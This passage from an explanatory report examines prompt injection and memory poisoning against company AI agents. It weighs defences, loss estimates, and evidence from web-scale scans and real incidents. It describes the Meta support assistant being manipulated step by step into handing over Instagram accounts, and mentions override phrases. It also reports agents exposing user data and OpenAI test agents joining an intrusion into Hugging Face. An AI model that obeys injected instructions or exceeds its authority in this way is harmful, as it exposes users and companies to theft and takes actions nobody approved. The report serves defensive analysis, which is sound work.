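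Ordinary code, not the agent, should therefore generate the approval screen. For a payment, the screen could show the recipient's name, the full account number, the amount, and when and from what source the account was added to the company's records. An employee who reads "account added three weeks ago from an email" has a reason to call and verify the account. The system should cancel the approval if any of these details changes before the payment goes out.

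Requiring approval also slows agents down, which creates pressure to drop the requirement. In the tests by Li and colleagues, agents often stopped to ask for confirmation and then failed to finish, so the researchers told them to complete every task without asking.

### Tasks that resist a plan made in advance

CaMeL can plan the payment of invoice 1182 because the steps are known before anyone opens the invoice. Li and colleagues found that this is true of most tasks in AgentDojo, where only 6 of 97 require an agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require a change of plan. An agent might discover at the checkout that it has to log in first, or that the site has emailed it a one-time code. Each task also includes at least one helpful instruction from an outside source, so an agent that ignores all outside instructions will fail. The table gives the results with GPT-4o.

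| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text for the model | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks proposed changes to the plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses the permitted tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Updates permissions during the task | 6.7% | 1.7% |
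| CaMeL | Fixes the whole program at the start | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main test. Its perfect security score therefore has little value here, since an agent that did nothing would get the same score. The researchers chose these tasks to be hard to plan, so the results don't show what share of a company's work CaMeL could handle. They also used older models, and better planners might anticipate more.

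The tasks that are hardest to plan also appear to be the easiest to attack. Ma and colleagues sort requests by how much the user leaves open. "Pay Harrow $4,800 at this account" specifies everything. "Pay invoice 1182" specifies the action but leaves the amount and the account to a document. "Do what Harrow's email asks" leaves even the action to the email. Attacks succeeded far more often on this last type, because an injected instruction looks just like the instructions the user asked the agent to follow.

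Longer plans with more branches can handle some of these cases. Foerster and colleagues had a planner prepare for pop-ups, failed clicks and other surprises. Its programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. Agents using such plans kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on computer tasks. However, each extra branch is another path an attacker can try to steer the agent into.

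COBRA's results show a similar loss. With Claude Sonnet 5 as both screen reader and planner, COBRA completed 38.8% of 361 computer tasks, compared with 51.0% when the same model worked without restrictions. With a small model reading the screen and GPT-5 planning, it completed 36.8%, compared with 23.5% for the small model alone. A separate planner can therefore improve performance when it is much more capable than the model it replaces, but the gain comes from the stronger model, not the restrictions.

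Some tasks are hard to plan in advance because each document determines what to do next, such as investigating a disputed delivery, setting up unfamiliar software from its instructions or answering incoming mail. A company can still separate this open-ended work from the actions that need protection. The mail agent could sort mail freely, but have no access to payments and produce only a list of invoice numbers. Ordinary code would then match each number to a purchase order and start a payment process fixed in advance.

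Replies to suppliers are harder to protect. Zingrillo and colleagues point out that two comments sent to the same address can differ only in meaning, which COBRA can't check. If the mail agent tells Harrow that the company accepts a 10% price increase, it has used the right tool, recipient and format.

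## How much harm has been seen in practice?

What a company can expect to lose each year through attacks on its agents depends on three quantities:

expected loss = N × p × L

N is the number of attempts that reach the agents in a year, p is the share that succeed, and L is the average loss per success. Suppose the example company's mail agent receives 20 doctored invoices a year, 2% of them succeed, and each success costs $4,800. The expected annual loss is 20 × 0.02 × $4,800 = $1,920. With 200 invoices a year, it is $19,200.

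Most of these experiments estimate how often an attack succeeds once someone attempts it. In Torres and colleagues' simulated office, for example, undefended agents stored about 98% of the false memories, which took effect about 60% of the time. The researchers sent all the messages themselves, so their results can't show how often real attackers try this.

### Four grades of evidence

| Grade | What it can establish | Cases |
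|---|---|---|
| Laboratory simulation | An attack works under conditions the researchers chose | The poisoned Wikipedia collection, the MemoryDojo task sequences, the million-agent simulation, the applicant database |
| Researcher's demonstration on a live product | A product that companies use had the weakness | EchoLeak, MemoryTrap, the ServiceNow ticket, the false memories planted in ChatGPT, Claude, Kimi and Gemini |
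| Attempt found in the wild | Someone other than a researcher is trying it | Links that plant memories in assistants, hidden instructions on web pages |
| Confirmed loss | Someone suffered harm | Instagram accounts stolen through Meta's support assistant |

The later grades are stronger evidence that harm occurs, but the cause is often harder to establish from them. Researchers can repeat a laboratory attack hundreds of times and change one thing at a time, whereas a confirmed loss is usually a single incident whose cause people dispute.

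### Companies that plant memories in assistants

The best-documented attempts at memory poisoning come from marketing. In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft (2026) described a practice they call AI recommendation poisoning, in which a company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. A defence that marks documents as untrusted would not cover this text, because it arrives as the user's request.

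Over 60 days, Microsoft looked at AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. All the companies were real businesses promoting themselves, and one was a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts were designed to store whole passages of advertising copy. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools such as CiteMET, a ready-made package for adding these buttons to a website.

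Microsoft's findings show that companies are trying this, but not that it works on people who click. Microsoft counted distinct prompts but gave no figures for clicks, stored memories or changed recommendations. Its most striking example, a finance chief who signs a costly cloud contract on a poisoned assistant's advice, is hypothetical. Microsoft also acknowledges that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported Copilot behaviours.

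Criminals seem to have been slower to take up the method. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, says that most demonstrations of memory poisoning still come from researchers and that attackers don't yet use it widely. This was in November, nine months after Microsoft's findings, and is consistent with them if he doesn't count marketers as attackers. Conscia sells security services, so Kasabji has little reason to play the threat down, but he can know only about attacks that somebody noticed.

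### Instructions on public web pages

Web pages are easier to study than company mailboxes because anyone can search them. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as demands to ignore earlier instructions. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections, and the others included tutorials and articles about prompt injection. The real ones were on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million.

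The researchers found another 3,312 injections through two services that scan internet servers. The table shows the apparent purposes of all the injections in the collection, some of which have more than one.

| Purpose | Injections | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by asking for useless output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
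| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal information | 13 | 10 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |

Most of these injections are part of a dispute between website owners and the AI companies that collect their text. In Common Crawl, site operators had placed about 81% of the injections on their own sites, and visitors had posted fewer than 2%. Of the 13 attempts at theft, nine were aimed at an assistant's standing instructions and four at other secrets. A company that uses an agent to screen job applicants has more reason to worry about the 48 injections that promoted a candidate.

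The researchers tested whether models obey such text by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, giving them each page in four formats. Models followed 3.9% of the injections when they received plain text and 1.1% when they received the page's HTML code, which shows that a passage is hidden. On plain text, small models followed 8% and the other groups between 2.4% and 3.4%. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

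As a rough estimate from these figures, an agent that opens 10,000 randomly chosen pages a week would encounter an injection about once every 12 weeks. If it followed 3% of these injections, it would follow one about every eight years, and most of those would be pranks or attempts to disrupt the agent.

But a company's agents don't open pages at random, and an attacker will put an instruction where the target is likely to read it. The search also missed pages behind a login, pages that show the instruction only to AI agents, and most injections in languages other than English. It couldn't find false facts either, because they contain none of the 3,963 phrases.

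Google searched several editions of the same archive and published its results in April 2026. It looked for typical phrases, had its Gemini model classify the matches, and then had people check the results. It found many pranks, attempts to influence search results and requests for AI agents to stay away. The few attempts at data theft were unsophisticated, and the one example it published was a website author's experiment. Some pages contained commands to delete the files on a reader's machine, but Google thought these were unlikely to succeed.

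Google reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google expects the number and sophistication of attacks to grow, because agents have become more valuable targets and attackers can use agents to automate their work. The forecast is reasonable, but Google saw little sign in its data that attackers had adopted the better techniques researchers published in 2025.

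### The Instagram accounts

The Meta case involves a real loss on a large scale. In March 2026, Meta introduced an AI support assistant that could resolve account problems from start to finish, including password resets. Attackers used it to take over other people's Instagram accounts. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* describes the method:

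1. The attacker starts a password reset for somebody else's account.
2. The attacker asks the assistant to change the email address on the account.
3. The assistant sends a confirmation code to the new address, which belongs to the attacker.
4. The attacker confirms the code, receives a reset link and locks the owner out.

The affected accounts included those of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official, both of which the attackers defaced with pro-Iranian images and messages, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Other attackers wanted short usernames to resell, two of which were reportedly worth more than $1 million together.

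Roth reports that Meta said in a notice filed with the state of Maine that hackers had likely taken over 20,225 accounts. The attacks lasted from 17 April to 31 May, according to All About Cookies' *Meta's AI Chatbot Handed Hackers Your Instagram Password. Here's What to Do*. But The Decoder reports that Meta had already switched off the vulnerable functions on the evening of 29 May. Users were still reporting lost accounts on 2 June, and members of the Telegram channels where the method circulated claimed that it still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. So the first fix may have been incomplete.

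Sources disagree about the cause. The Decoder calls the attack essentially a prompt injection. Torres and colleagues cite the incidents as evidence that agents are easy to manipulate with false information. Meta told Maine that the assistant had worked as intended and that a bug in separate code had failed to verify the email address properly. This explanation suits Meta, since a bug is easier to fix than a model's judgment. Both explanations involve a missing check outside the model. A confirmation sent to the address already on file would have stopped the attack, even if the attacker had persuaded the assistant.

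The assistant was a confused deputy, and the published reports don't describe any poisoned memory, false document or message from another agent. The case is strong evidence that attackers will exploit an agent with too much authority, but it doesn't show that they have profited from the subtler methods researchers study. Also, the direct victims were account holders, not a company whose agent paid the wrong supplier.

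### Failures without an outside attacker

Agents have also caused security incidents on their own. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, recalls a March report that one of Meta's internal agents had exposed sensitive user data to unauthorised people.

In July 2026, many agents that OpenAI was testing exchanged messages and joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The intrusion was real, but it grew out of a security test and no outside attacker directed it. The incident is a poor guide to how often an agent that processes invoices would misbehave, because such tests ask agents to find and exploit weaknesses, while companies give agents routine work and lasting access to business systems.

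### Why the counts mislead

Victims have reasons not to disclose incidents. IBTimes UK's *'The Chatbot Asked No Questions'* shows that Meta at first gave no number of affected users. The figure of 20,225 became public through a legal filing. Laws that require such filings generally cover personal data, so if the example company loses $4,800 to a false Harrow account, it may have no duty to tell anyone except its bank and insurer.

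The company may also not know what to report. Three weeks pass between the fraudulent letter and the payment, and perhaps another month before Harrow complains. If the log doesn't show which memories the payment agent recalled, an investigator will probably classify the case as ordinary invoice fraud. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), the Cisco researcher Idan Habler describes a related problem he calls trust laundering. Once an agent mixes untrusted data with trusted data, the result looks like normal reasoning and is very hard to trace.

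Other errors make the problem look larger than it is. The AI-generated summary of *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, mentions over 50 companies, although Microsoft had found 50 prompts from 31 companies. AI News (2026) reported that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", but Google had found instructions on pages and had not observed any agent obeying them. Counting injections instead of websites can also exaggerate the problem. In the study by Khodayari and colleagues, 1,463 injections ask for a story in the same words, and all of them are on two websites.

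Many of the organisations that publish these numbers also sell a remedy. Forcepoint, the security company that proposed risk scores for memories, also published a warning about the attacks those scores are meant to catch, according to ITPro. Microsoft's post includes searches written for its own security product. The findings may still be right, and Microsoft published enough examples for others to look for the same kind of attack. But a vendor has more reason to publish a search that found 50 attacks than one that found none.

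### What a company can measure for itself

A company can estimate all three quantities in the formula from its own records and tests, and these estimates will usually be more useful than published totals.

To count attempts, a company can follow Microsoft's advice and search emails, chat messages and records of clicks for links that open an AI assistant with words such as "remember" or "trusted source" in the prompt. A click doesn't prove that the assistant stored anything, so the company should then check what it has saved for the people who clicked. The company can also search invoices for typical injection phrases, but someone has to read the matches, because more than half of those in Common Crawl were false alarms. Neither search finds lies that contain no such wording. To find those, the company can count how many requests to change bank details turn out to be fraudulent when an employee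 checks them with the supplier.

To estimate the success rate, the company can send harmless test invoices, listing a bank account it controls instead of the thief's, through a separate copy of its system. It should record the rates for writing, retrieval and use separately to see which stage needs a better defence. The results apply only to the attacks tested and to the current model, harness and memory system.

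The size of past losses is harder to establish because some may still be undiscovered. The company could pick 100 supplier accounts at random and confirm each one by phone. If all 100 are genuine, up to about 3% of all its supplier accounts could still be fraudulent. Checking only accounts added or changed in the past year would find more fraud for the same effort, but the result would not apply to the other accounts.

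A company could also test its records by having an employee pick 20 past payments and try to trace each account number back to the document or person it came from. If she can trace only 12, a report of no known agent incidents is weak evidence that none occurred, because the company could not have identified the source of a false number in the other eight.
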